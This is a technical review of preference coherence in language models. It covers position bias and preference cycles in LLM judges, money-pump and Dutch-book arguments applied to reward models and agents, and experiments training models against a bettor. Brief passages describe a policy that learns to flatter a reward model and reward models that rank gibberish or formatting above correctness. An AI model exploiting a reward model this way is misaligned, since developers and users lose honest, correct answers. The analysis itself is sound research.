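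The number of orderings follows no simple pattern. Gemma 4 has one for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, while Qwen 3.6 has about three for moral dilemmas and one for jokes. Human answers to the moral dilemmas had an effective number of 2.6 orderings. The main human ordering, with 59% of the weight, prioritizes children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, prioritizes doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ordering for moral dilemmas resembles the main human one.

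On factual questions, extra orderings look more like confusion than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st in its main ordering and third in two others. About 14% of triples that included Denver broke the condition, compared with 6% overall.

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But multiple orderings can't fully explain why the condition fails. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the mixture contains only one ordering, yet the excess shortfall is nearly 8 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Gemma 4 has the same mismatch on three of its four tasks. Other possible causes are bias towards particular letters and noise that is correlated across items, which Chawla and colleagues acknowledge their method can't separate from multiple orderings.

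### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, studied choices about what to do rather than judgements of quality. They had 20 models from ten providers choose one of two tasks and then start on it. Each pair consisted of either two Quora-style questions or two pieces of professional work from the GDPval benchmark.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles. The correlation between a general capability index and the logarithm of the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Models with a strong bias towards one position make this result less convincing. If a model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are random too, and a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions and −0.25 for GDPval, which is indistinguishable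 from zero with 13 models.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model because cyclic choices "are incoherent either way". That is reasonable if the only question is whether the choices can be trusted, but the two causes call for different remedies. Presenting each pair in both orders exposes a model that always picks the first option, but the judge with three criteria would give the same cyclic verdicts in either order.

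Greater decisiveness could also explain part of the trend. A cycle appears 25% of the time when three options have equal Bradley-Terry scores, but less than 3% of the time when neighboring scores are 2 apart. Wang and colleagues found that preferences also became stronger with capability (a correlation of 0.51 on the Quora questions), so the more capable models may have fewer cycles because fewer of their choices are close.

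### Transitive judges that depend on presentation

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. Every model preferred a portfolio with higher return and lower risk. When two choices among three portfolios implied the third, the models made the implied choice 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

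The same models did badly when both options were the same portfolio. An indifferent chooser should pick each label half the time, which scores 1 on the researchers' index. Always picking the same label scores 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Using randomly chosen labels made no meaningful difference, which suggests the bias was towards a position rather than the letter A or B.

Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Gemma 4 31B scored lowest on this test, at 0.122, which corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds.

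Buchanan and Foster point out that a position bias between identical portfolios does no harm, and that the instability affects actual choices only when the model is nearly indifferent. But they computed the transitivity scores after averaging each comparison over both orders, so the scores describe a corrected version of the model, not the one a user queries once.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found the same combination in four judges that compared summaries of news articles. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Yet among triples in which all three verdicts stayed the same after the swap, at most 1.7% were cyclic.

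Selection partly explains that low rate. Only 117 to 365 of the 800 triples qualified in each setting, and requiring stable verdicts probably removes many of the close calls in which cycles are most likely. When Zarei and colleagues let the judges answer "equal", DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of disagreement between the two orders rose from 53% to 70%, even though it gave that answer for only one pair in 1,200 with the article placed first.

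A judge can produce a useful ranking even when most of its verdicts change with the order of the pair. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts and student essays, and counted these verdicts as ties. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of the pairs of school texts, and GPT-5.4 nano for 78%. But the two models' rankings agreed with the teachers' almost equally well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69), because Gemma was much more consistent on pairs that were far apart in quality than on close ones.

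Brocai and Becker found essentially no strict cycles in any model. Most failures of transitivity had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A beats C", which is what one would expect from a judge that can't detect small differences.

An absence of cycles doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports every comparison according to the shuffled order. It never produces a cycle, but its rankings from two runs are unrelated. When they had models prioritise emergency patients and people in need of housing, Llama was best at avoiding cycles within a run, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs.

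### Learning from a judge that cycles

Some researchers want training to respect cycles instead of averaging them away. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) replaces the single score with a list of numbers for each response. With two numbers per response, a simple version computes the preference for $y$ over $y'$ as

$$s(y,y')=v_1v_2'-v_2v_1'.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$. Three responses spaced equally around a circle of radius 1 form a cycle, because each beats the next with $s\approx 0.87$, or a probability of about 70%. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on this idea.

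Such a model can represent a cycle, but its preferences no longer determine which response is best for a policy to give. *Nash learning* looks for the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. For the cyclic judge above, that policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth of the time each, although the judge's fitted scores rank A first. No opponent can beat this policy more than half the time. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the solution is a single response exactly when one response beats all the others, so cycles among the losing responses don't change it.

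Zhang, Yu and colleagues extend this approach to judges with several criteria. For each prompt, their method trains the policy on the criterion it currently does worst on, against an opponent kept close to a reference model. The judge preferred this policy's answers about two thirds of the time when comparing them with those of a policy trained on a weighted sum of the criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the full method scored 55.4 and a version that used one overall verdict scored 55.3, so keeping the criteria separate helped little there.

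These methods treat the judge's cycles as preferences worth preserving, which makes sense for the judge with three criteria. But a cycle that comes from position bias is a mistake, so there is no reason to preserve it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues reduce the risk of preserving such cycles by querying the judge five times and averaging over both orders before they train on its verdicts.

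## When an inconsistent ranking becomes a money pump

The standard money pump requires an agent with cyclic preferences, such as one that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model's scores can't produce such a cycle, because they put all texts in a single order. But an agent that acts on those scores can still lose money repeatedly if two wordings of the same outcome get different scores and somebody else controls the wording.

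### Selling an agent what it already has

Suppose a software agent that books travel already holds a seat on a flight, which the airline can describe as $a$ or $a'$. The agent's evaluator scores the first description at 1 and the second at 3, in units of money, so the agent will pay anything less than 2 to change the description from $a$ to $a'$. A dealer charges it 1.9 for the change. The description then reverts to $a$ at no charge, and the dealer makes the same offer again.

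| Step | Description | Score | Total paid | Score minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent buys $a'$ | $a'$ | 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Description reverts | $a$ | 1 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| Agent buys $a'$ again | $a'$ | 3 | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Description reverts | $a$ | 1 | 3.8 | −2.8 |

Each purchase looks like a gain of 0.1 and each reversion costs 2, so the agent loses 1.9 per round while keeping the same seat. The first purchase is already a bad deal for anyone who cares only about the seat. After the reversion, the agent is also worse off by its own scores, because it has the same text it started with and less money.

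This redescription pump is an original construction, not a published result. The closest published idea is a remark in Ivanković's *Book Review* (2022) of José Luis Bermúdez's book on framing. The review suggests that preferences that vary with the frame might lead to similar loops if they simply moved people to act and were reversible.

The general case is also easy to derive. Let the agent swap text $s$ for text $t$ at price $p$ whenever $p<r(t)-r(s)$, and let the description of what it holds change between trades. If the agent ends up with the text it began with, all the changes in score along the way add up to zero. Whatever the score gained through trades, it must have lost through redescriptions. Therefore

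$$\text{total paid}\;<\;\text{net fall in score from redescriptions}.$$

If all wordings of an outcome have the same score, the right-hand side is zero, and the dealer can only lose money on the loop. If the scores of two wordings differ by $g > 0$, the dealer can charge any price below $g$ each time around the loop. So for an agent that acts on a single score and meets the conditions below, description invariance is necessary and sufficient to block the pump.

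The dealer in a money pump profits by finding two wordings of one outcome with very different scores, and researchers who attack a reward model with paraphrases look for much the same thing. If the model is robust to these attacks, so that no equivalent rewording can change a score by more than some small amount, the dealer can't earn more than that amount per redescription. Adversarial robustness can also mean resistance to attackers who look for texts that the model ranks differently from a trusted judge, but this kind doesn't guarantee a limit on the dealer's profit.

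Economists have a related result about consumers. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) gives the example of a consumer who buys one unit of the first good and two of the second when their prices are 1 and 2. Later the prices are 2 and 1, and the consumer buys two units of the first and one of the second. Each bundle cost 5 when purchased and would have cost 4 in the other period, so a dealer who bought each bundle at the cheaper time and sold it to the consumer would make 2 in total. Purchases allow no such profit if and only if a single utility function, measured in money, explains each one as the best value at the prices of the day. The theorem describes goods by their quantities, so wording plays no role in it, but wording can affect the choices of an agent that reads about its options in prose.

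### What the pump needs

**A money pump requires an agent that acts on the scores.** A reward model only assigns them. During training, a policy that discovered $a'$ would keep using it, because nobody changes the wording back. The developers can still lose, because the policy will give up anything worth less than 2 points to get the higher-scoring wording. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics test, for one reward model, a box around the final answer outweighed correctness in more than a fifth of the pairs. This is the same kind of gap, but the loss is in correct answers rather than money.

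Human examples often fail this condition too. Ivanković observes that most of Bermúdez's cases involve people struggling to decide, and asks whether their "preferences" are just considerations they are weighing. Agamemnon sees one act both as obeying Artemis and as murdering his daughter, but he isn't trading back and forth, and he couldn't undo the sacrifice and then choose it again.

**The agent has to care about outcomes, not strings.** If it valued the phrase $a'$ for its own sake, it bought something it wanted, and then someone took it away. A homeowner who keeps paying to repaint a wall that vandals keep scraping is in a similar position. The homeowner has bad luck, and perhaps a reason to stop painting, but not inconsistent preferences.

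Some theorists treat wording as part of what people choose. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) covers models in which a person's utility depends on how language describes the world. Bermúdez argues in *Against extensionality* (2022) that people always choose between *framed* outcomes. Lau replies in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that one can accept rational framing effects without giving up extensionality (also called description invariance) if frames are among the objects of choice.

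On Lau's proposal, $a$ and $a'$ are different goods, so the pump doesn't prove that the ranking is inconsistent. This is a poor defence of a booking agent, because its owner wanted a seat, however it was described. We need to know what an agent is for to decide whether $a$ and $a'$ are different goods. The scores alone can't show this, because they vary with the wording whether or not the wording is supposed to matter.

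**The pump works only if someone other than the agent controls the description.** An agent that can write its own labels will rename $a$ as $a'$ for free, and one that can stop the label from reverting will pay at most once.

Sensitivity to descriptions can even be useful to someone who controls them. Bermúdez cites an experiment in which children could have a small treat now or a bigger one if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" waited 13 minutes on average, while those told to think of them as yummy and chewy waited 5. Someone who knows this about themselves can pick the description that helps, but a booking agent mostly reads descriptions that sellers wrote.

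**The agent has to lack the memory or foresight to refuse.** An agent that knows the label will revert compares ending up with $a$ without paying, worth 1, with ending up with $a$ after paying 1.9, worth −0.9, and declines. An agent that remembers one round can work out the same thing.

An agent with foresight can still lose money. Suppose a second flight, B, scores 2 however the airline describes it. Today the airline describes the agent's seat on the first flight as $a'$, which scores 3. Tomorrow it will describe the seat as $a$, which scores 1, and offer a free swap to B. The agent can predict that it will accept, since 2 is more than 1. Under today's descriptions it prefers the first flight, so it pays 0.5 today to make the booking unchangeable. It could have kept the same seat for free by refusing the swap.

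This version is also original, but it adapts the upfront payment that Gustafsson uses against cyclic preferences. It works only if the agent judges tomorrow's result by today's wording. An agent that first put every option into one standard description would be safe from this pump, but its scores would no longer depend on wording.

### Three faults that come apart

Error, dependence on wording and cycles can each occur without the others. The examples that follow are constructed to show this.

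The earlier judge with three criteria depended on wording, since clarity and brevity are matters of wording, but a similar judge can have a cycle that doesn't. Suppose a judge reads the price, travel time and legroom of flights from a database and picks whichever flight wins on two of the three. Rephrasing the flights' descriptions can't affect its verdicts, but the judge can still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A dealer can then use trades alone to pump money from an agent that follows those preferences.

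A scorer that rewards flattery can be perfectly coherent. Suppose it gives a flattering answer 3 and an honest one 1, however they are phrased. A dealer could charge an agent with these preferences 1.9 to swap the honest answer for the flattering one, but would then have to pay the agent more than 2 to swap back, so the dealer can't profit. A policy trained against this scorer will still learn to flatter. If the developers value the honest answer at 3 and the flattering one at 1, they lose 2 in value each time the policy flatters.

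A reward model that exactly reproduced people's choices between surgery and radiation for lung cancer would give scores that change with the wording, but only because people's choices do. The model would make no errors, and its preferences would contain no cycles.

| Evaluator and use | Fault | Can a dealer pump the agent? | Who loses | By whose standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority over three criteria, guiding an agent | Cycle | Yes, by trades alone | The agent, or whoever's money it spends | The agent's own preferences |
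| Flattery scorer, training a policy | Error | No | Developers and users | What the developers meant to reward |
| Wording-sensitive score, guiding an agent that meets all four conditions | Dependence on wording | Yes, if someone changes the description | The agent, or whoever's money it spends | The agent's own score for the text it began with |
| Wording-sensitive score, training a policy | Dependence on wording | No, because nothing reverts | Developers, if the policy gives up content for wording | What the developers meant to reward |
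| Score for an agent that values wording itself | None | No | The agent, when someone changes the wording | Its own, but no trade was a mistake |

Real exploits can combine faults. Ranking Zhang, Huo and colleagues' trained gibberish above a GPT-5 answer is an error, but one reward model also scored that gibberish about 37 points above random gibberish. An agent that acted on those scores would give up a great deal to exchange one meaningless page for another. A consistent preference for flattery could do much more harm in practice, yet a dealer could never use it to run a money pump.

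### What a money-pump argument proves

Gustafsson's argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't depend on how common dealers are, because it assumes that preferences that would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. The idea is that nobody should count as rational merely because they have been lucky in the offers they get. Developers can accept this and still want to know how likely the bad situation is. For a wording-sensitive agent, that depends largely on who writes the descriptions it reads.

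Planning ahead can lead an agent with cyclic preferences to pay a large sum. Gustafsson extends the money pump that takes payment first so that an agent with full foresight pays over \$1,000,000 for something it could have kept for free. The extension assumes that adding the same small sum to every option doesn't change the agent's preferences among them.

The most criticised premise is *decision-tree separability*, the idea that what it is rational to choose now depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those already gone. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this deprives agents of an obvious defence. A person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions could look at the whole series of offers, pick an ending in which they have not been money-pumped, and stick to that plan.

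Gustafsson considers six versions of this defence, known as *resolute choice*, and rejects them all. In one, the agent sticks to the plan even when it would rather not. If its preferences already include everything it cares about, it is then choosing what it likes less. In another, the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. This avoids the loss but looks like an admission that the old preferences were at fault, so Gustafsson writes that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". In a third, the agent sees avoiding a money pump as valuable in itself. Gustafsson replies that once the agent has lost the chance to keep A for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

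These replies seem good as arguments about rationality, but they don't show that a machine will be pumped. An engineer can give a booking agent a rule against buying the same seat twice, and the rule will work whether or not a philosopher can justify it at the moment of choice. But the rule leaves the inconsistency in place, and the agent would still pay 1.9 for a better description of some other seat.

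According to one answer to the LessWrong post, the arguments get their force from assuming that we want to describe a system as achieving things in the world. A booking agent fits that description, but a frozen reward model doesn't obviously fit it. This is another reason to test the reward model directly for invariance, and to reserve talk of money pumps for the agents that act on its scores.

Gustafsson rebuts the charge that money-pump arguments would also condemn ordinary preferences. In one example, a dealer offers ever larger sums in an endless series, but takes everything back, plus a fee, from anyone who never stops accepting. Someone who simply likes money seems bound to accept each offer and so to lose. Gustafsson answers that an agent who looks ahead can't be required to accept them all, because it would then foresee the loss and turn down the first. It will still miss out on money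 wherever it stops, since one more offer would have been better. A money pump must therefore make the agent pay for something it could have kept for free. Missing a gain isn't enough, because ordinary preferences would then fail too.

### From avoiding pumps to maximising utility

Writers on AI safety have often drawn a much stronger conclusion from such arguments: that advanced agents will come to act as if they maximised expected utility, because anything else wastes resources. The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects this conclusion in comments on *Why Not Subagents*, and the best-known theorem doesn't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence (adding the same chance of a third prize to two options doesn't reverse the preference between them) and continuity (roughly,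 no prize is so good or so bad that tiny chances of it outweigh everything else). The theorem doesn't involve pumps, traders or losses, so deriving the axioms from losses requires pump arguments, with premises like separability.

A narrower theorem does hold. Suppose that for every pair of outcomes an agent has a fixed price, positive or negative, for swapping one for the other. If a dealer can't profit from any loop of swaps at those prices, the agent's preferences have no cycles, because a dealer could charge the agent at each step of a cycle. The theorem assumes completeness, since the agent must have a price for every pair, and it assumes that the price depends only on the outcomes. It doesn't cover the booking agent, whose price for the same seat depends on what the dealer calls it.

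The most active dispute is over completeness. Suppose someone can't compare an apple with an orange, and can't compare a slightly bruised apple with the orange either. They may swap the apple for the orange, and later the orange for the bruised apple. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they end up with a worse apple than they started with. This pump is *non-forcing* because they could equally well have refused either swap.

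Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. A person who has given up the good apple therefore keeps the orange instead of taking the bruised apple. Gustafsson replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this abandons separability and is a form of resolute choice that the book had already criticised. When the person chooses between the orange and the bruised apple, nothing on offer is better than the bruised apple, so there is no reason then to rule it out. The wish to avoid pumps can't justify the rule by itself, because complete preferences would avoid them too. The book also builds a pump that forces a loss on people with gaps in their preferences, using the principle that one shouldn't take a path that may end worse and can't end better.

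Thornley's argument seems stronger as a prediction about machines. The rule decides only between options when the agent prefers neither, so an agent can follow it without choosing anything it likes less than the alternative. Gustafsson's sharper objection to resolute choice, that it requires people to act against their own preferences, therefore doesn't apply to gaps. It does apply to cycles, because an agent that prefers C to A but sticks to a plan of keeping A must turn down something it prefers. That makes cycles a more serious defect than gaps, and Gustafsson agrees that this milder kind of resoluteness doesn't prevent the money pump for cycles.

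### Agents that can't compare everything

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that gaps in preferences can leave an agent worse off even without a dealer to exploit them. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it only if both agree. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. So if they can't swap mushroom directly for pepperoni, they can get stuck with mushroom, although both prefer pepperoni.

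John and David could do better by agreeing beforehand that John will give up the first veto and David the second. If one of these swaps comes up more often than the other, they can make each promise binding with a probability chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is then that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has a reason to fill them in and become a utility maximiser.

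Thornley replies that the veto causes the loss, not the gaps. A pair who could see the pepperoni offer coming would accept anchovy on the way to it. If they couldn't see it coming, they would never learn what they had missed and so feel no pressure to change. Wentworth responds that real agents look ahead without knowing exactly which offers will come, and that small decision trees hide this. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If pepperoni has a 50% chance of being offered later, accepting anchovy now is a gamble that the pair can compare with keeping mushroom, and if they can't rank the two, neither choice is a clear mistake.

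Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives this side of the argument some formal support. It proposes a rule under which an agent drops any plan it now finds acceptable if that plan was clearly worse at an earlier point than another plan it now finds acceptable. An agent that follows the rule avoids both forcing and non-forcing money pumps, and with backward induction it does so even when chance events intervene. The proofs don't require the agent's preferences to be complete, but they do require that the preferences contain no loop in which every step is at least as good as the one before and some step is strictly better.

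Petersen also answers the worry that such a rule would fill in the gaps in the agent's preferences anyway, one choice at a time. Suppose a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay. Anyone can now predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay, because it was free to go either way at the start. The argument is less straightforward when the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, but Petersen proves that even then some sets of options stay incomparable, however many choices the agent faces.

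Petersen's condition about loops matters for pairwise judges that report ties. Brocai and Becker found many cases in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. Gustafsson describes the same pattern with coffee. A drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste that three lumps are sweeter than one, and prefers three.

If the ties are true indifference, the pattern is one of the loops that coherence forbids. A dealer can pay a short-sighted agent a tiny bonus to trade A for B and another to trade B for C, then charge it a larger sum to return to A. If the ties are gaps in the ranking, a tiny bonus may not persuade the agent to trade, and an agent that remembers giving up A can refuse C. An agent that trades on a judge's verdicts is therefore vulnerable to the dealer if slightly improving one of two tied texts always breaks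 the tie.

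## Measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss

A money pump that costs an agent a penny and one that costs it a week's wages both show that its preferences are inconsistent, but the second inconsistency seems much worse. Economists and statisticians measure the size of an inconsistency by the amount of money a dealer could be certain to take from the agent. They developed this method for purchases and probabilities, and only part of it carries over to evaluators of text.

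### The money pump index

Economists usually infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost 3 less, they must value the first at least 3 more than the second. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three shopping trips. The table shows what each basket would have cost on each trip, with the actual purchase in bold.

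| Trip | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **11** | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | **9** | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 13 | **15** |

On trip 1, the shopper paid 3 extra to have basket 1 instead of basket 2. On trip 2, they paid 2 extra to have basket 2 instead of basket 1. A dealer who bought each of these baskets on the trip when it was cheap, and sold it to the shopper on the other, would make 5. The *money pump index*, which Echenique and colleagues proposed in 2011, divides this profit by what the shopper spent on the trips in the loop:

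$$\frac{3+2}{11+9}=25\%.$$

Trips 2 and 3 form another loop, with an index of (1 + 2)/(9 + 15) = 12.5%. A loop through all three trips gives (3 + 1 + 3)/(11 + 9 + 15) = 20%. The usual summary for a shopper is the average over the loops, which is about 19% for these three.

Computing that average exactly is impractical for longer records. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible loops of length ten alone, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Kader estimates the average by sampling loops at random. In 26 weeks of grocery data from 494 households, 396 had at least one inconsistent loop, and their average index was about 6%.

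The average doesn't depend on how many loops there are, so a shopper with a single loop at 25% looks worse than one with a thousand loops at 20%. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that the index can also jump. Suppose basket 1 had cost 9 on trip 2, with the other costs unchanged. The first loop would still count, with an index of 3/20 = 15%. At 9.01, basket 1 would have cost more than the shopper spent that day, so choosing basket 2 would no longer show that they preferred it to basket 1, and the loop's index would fall to zero.

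Lanier and colleagues use the largest total profit a dealer could make from the whole record, which doesn't jump in this way. For Kader's shopper it is 7, from the loop through all three trips. They prove that this total equals the least money the shopper can have wasted, whatever their utility function. The dealer's profit therefore measures how far the shopper is from the nearest consistent one. This standard is stricter than Echenique's. Someone who buys one loaf at a price of 1 and then, after a pay rise, two loaves at a price of 2 has no inconsistent loop on Echenique's index, but a dealer could still make 1 by buying the loaves when they were cheaper.

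### De Finetti's theorem

For beliefs, the counterpart of a money pump is a Dutch book. By de Finetti's theorem, an agent's probabilities for a finite list of events with known logical relations allow no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all those probabilities.

To measure incoherence, let a bettor put a stake $b_i$ on each event $E_i$ at the agent's stated probability $p_i$, with a negative stake for a bet against the event. If $E_i(\omega)$ is 1 when the event happens in outcome $\omega$ and 0 when it doesn't, the largest profit the bettor can guarantee per unit staked is

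$$L(p)=\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\big(E_i(\omega)-p_i\big).$$

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The bettor sells the forecaster half a bet on each party, collects 0.60 in total, and pays out 0.50 whoever wins, for a guaranteed profit of 0.10.

That profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecast, which gives each party 50% and so changes each stated probability by 0.10. The two numbers are always equal if distance means the largest change to any one probability. Let $q$ be the nearest coherent forecast. If $q$ were correct, the bettor's average profit would be $\sum_i b_i(q_i-p_i)$, which can't exceed the largest gap between $q_i$ and $p_i$ because the stakes total at most 1. The profit in the worst outcome can't exceed the average, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed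 the distance. By the minimax theorem, the best set of bets reaches this limit.

An earlier measure treats the same gap as more serious near 0 or 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagined the forecaster as a market maker whose prices move as people trade. With $p$ for the probability of an event and $q$ for that of its negation, the guaranteed profit is

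$$-2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

For a question and its negation, the measure gives about 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60% and about 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%, although both pairs miss a total of 100% by ten points. The researchers applied this measure to ten logical rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did at least as badly as the 50% and 60% pair on 58% of the negation checks built from prediction-site questions.

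### Dutch books against language models

Testing one rule at a time can miss inconsistencies that only appear when several answers are combined. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) computed the largest guaranteed profit over whole sets of answers. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they showed fifteen models 60 days of the stock's returns and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. The ranges combine into 14 events, such as "in one of the two middle ranges". Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

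In one case, GPT-OSS-120B, the main model studied, assigned probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, although the parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a bet on each part and sells a third of a bet on the whole makes a third of the difference, or about 0.011, whatever the stock does.

GPT-OSS-120B's average was much lower, at 0.002, but still about forty times what rounding could explain. It was the most coherent of the fifteen models, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed far less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216.

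Irrelevant remarks increased GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence by as much as a factor of ten. The researchers added a note in which the person asking mentioned, for example, drinking coffee that morning, having a phone battery at 70%, or having a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling was among the most harmful. All 14 questions in a set carried the same note, so the measure didn't compare answers with and without it, and a remark that shifted every answer consistently would not have affected the score. The gut feeling probably does harm by pulling the answers for an event and its opposite towards the same number. If both reached 70%, the guaranteed profit would be 0.20.

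Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. Asking about all 14 events in one query almost eliminated it. The model could apparently make its answers consistent when it saw the events together, but that doesn't help users who ask one question at a time.

Averaging over different wordings is another matter. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked newer models questions that depend on a hidden fact, such as which of three faults a machine has. Each model gave the probability of an event $X$, the probability of each possible fault $z$, and the probability of $X$ given each fault, all in separate calls. The answers should satisfy

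$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z).$$

Potash posed some of the questions in three wordings. The average size of the gap between the two sides was 0.26 in log-odds (about 6 percentage points near the middle of the scale) for both GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging across wordings would remove much of the problem, but Gemini's persisted. The estimated gap that would remain however many wordings were averaged was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

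Nearly all the models passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of the possible faults added up to 100%. On the harder identity, the best two, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of under 2 percentage points. But Gemini's average gap reached 0.64 in log-odds on claims that combined several linked facts with evidence described only in words. The simpler checks alone would not have revealed this incoherence.

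### A bettor who can combine only a few statements

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) offers a theory of how the result depends on the strength of the search. It proposes measuring how well a language model understands a set of words by how little a bettor can gain from its answers. The bettor may combine at most $k$ statements, which must be linked by a rule of inference. With two statements, the bettor can exploit inconsistent prices for a claim and its negation, or for the same claim asked in two ways. With three, the bettor can also exploit inconsistent prices for "A", "B" and "A and B".

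The bettor's best profit equals the largest distance from coherence within any permitted group of at most $k$ statements, so the bettor can't exploit inconsistencies that only appear in larger groups. Suppose a forecaster gives three rival candidates a 50% chance each. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, since they add up to 100%, so a bettor limited to two statements can't make a guaranteed profit. A bettor who can use three sells a third of a bet on each candidate, collects 0.50, pays out at most 0.33, and keeps about 0.17. Similar examples exist for any group size. If ten rivals each get one chance in nine, any nine of the probabilities are compatible, and only a bettor who can combine all ten makes a guaranteed profit.

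For a fixed $k$, a computer can check all the groups in a reasonable time, but checking everything together is NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every case. Thirty independent yes-or-no statements allow about a billion combinations of true and false. Andrews and Sarkar could find an exact solution because their 14 events distinguish only four outcomes.

Dragonevskiy concludes that any limited agent can be coherent only up to some level, and predicts that a model trained against a bettor limited to $k$ statements will become coherent on new examples of patterns with up to $k$ statements, but not on patterns that need $k+1$. The theorem doesn't imply this prediction, because it describes only what a bettor can find. A network trained on pairs could still learn something that also helps with triples.

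### What happened when the prediction was tested

Dragonevskiy tested the prediction on a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. Training penalised the model for the largest profit a bettor could make by betting on two statements. The bettor could exploit negations and differences between a Russian and an English question format. Training also penalised inaccurate probabilities for statements known to be true or false. A control model was trained only to answer factual questions. The table gives averages over ten runs, except for the untrained model.

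| Measure on new material | Untrained | Facts only | Facts, bettor and accuracy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from transitivity (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The first half of the prediction largely held. Negations of new statements became almost perfectly coherent, though part of the gain came from the accuracy penalty, which alone cut the control's figure to 0.118. In a repeat with Phi-3.5, a model from another developer, coherence mostly carried over to a phrasing of negation that was not in the training data. The profit with the new phrasing was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for the control and almost zero with the familiar phrasing.

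The second half did worse. Transitivity involves three statements (if A is older than B and B is older than C, then A is older than C), and the bettor never used it during training. Transitivity improved anyway, in all ten runs. The untrained model had little incoherence of this kind, so the clearer effect is that training against the bettor prevented the damage caused by training on facts alone.

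An earlier experiment, with four runs and no accuracy penalty, also tested "A and B". The bettor's profit was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after, which Dragonevskiy counts as support for the prediction. But the control's profit rose to 0.118, so training against the bettor again seems to have prevented a rise. Compared with the control, the results for both three-statement patterns contradict the prediction.

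In that earlier experiment, two of the four runs also became coherent in a useless way. A model can avoid a guaranteed loss to a bettor by answering 50% to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agree with one another but not with the facts. With the accuracy penalty, eight of the ten runs met the standard Dragonevskiy had set for avoiding this.

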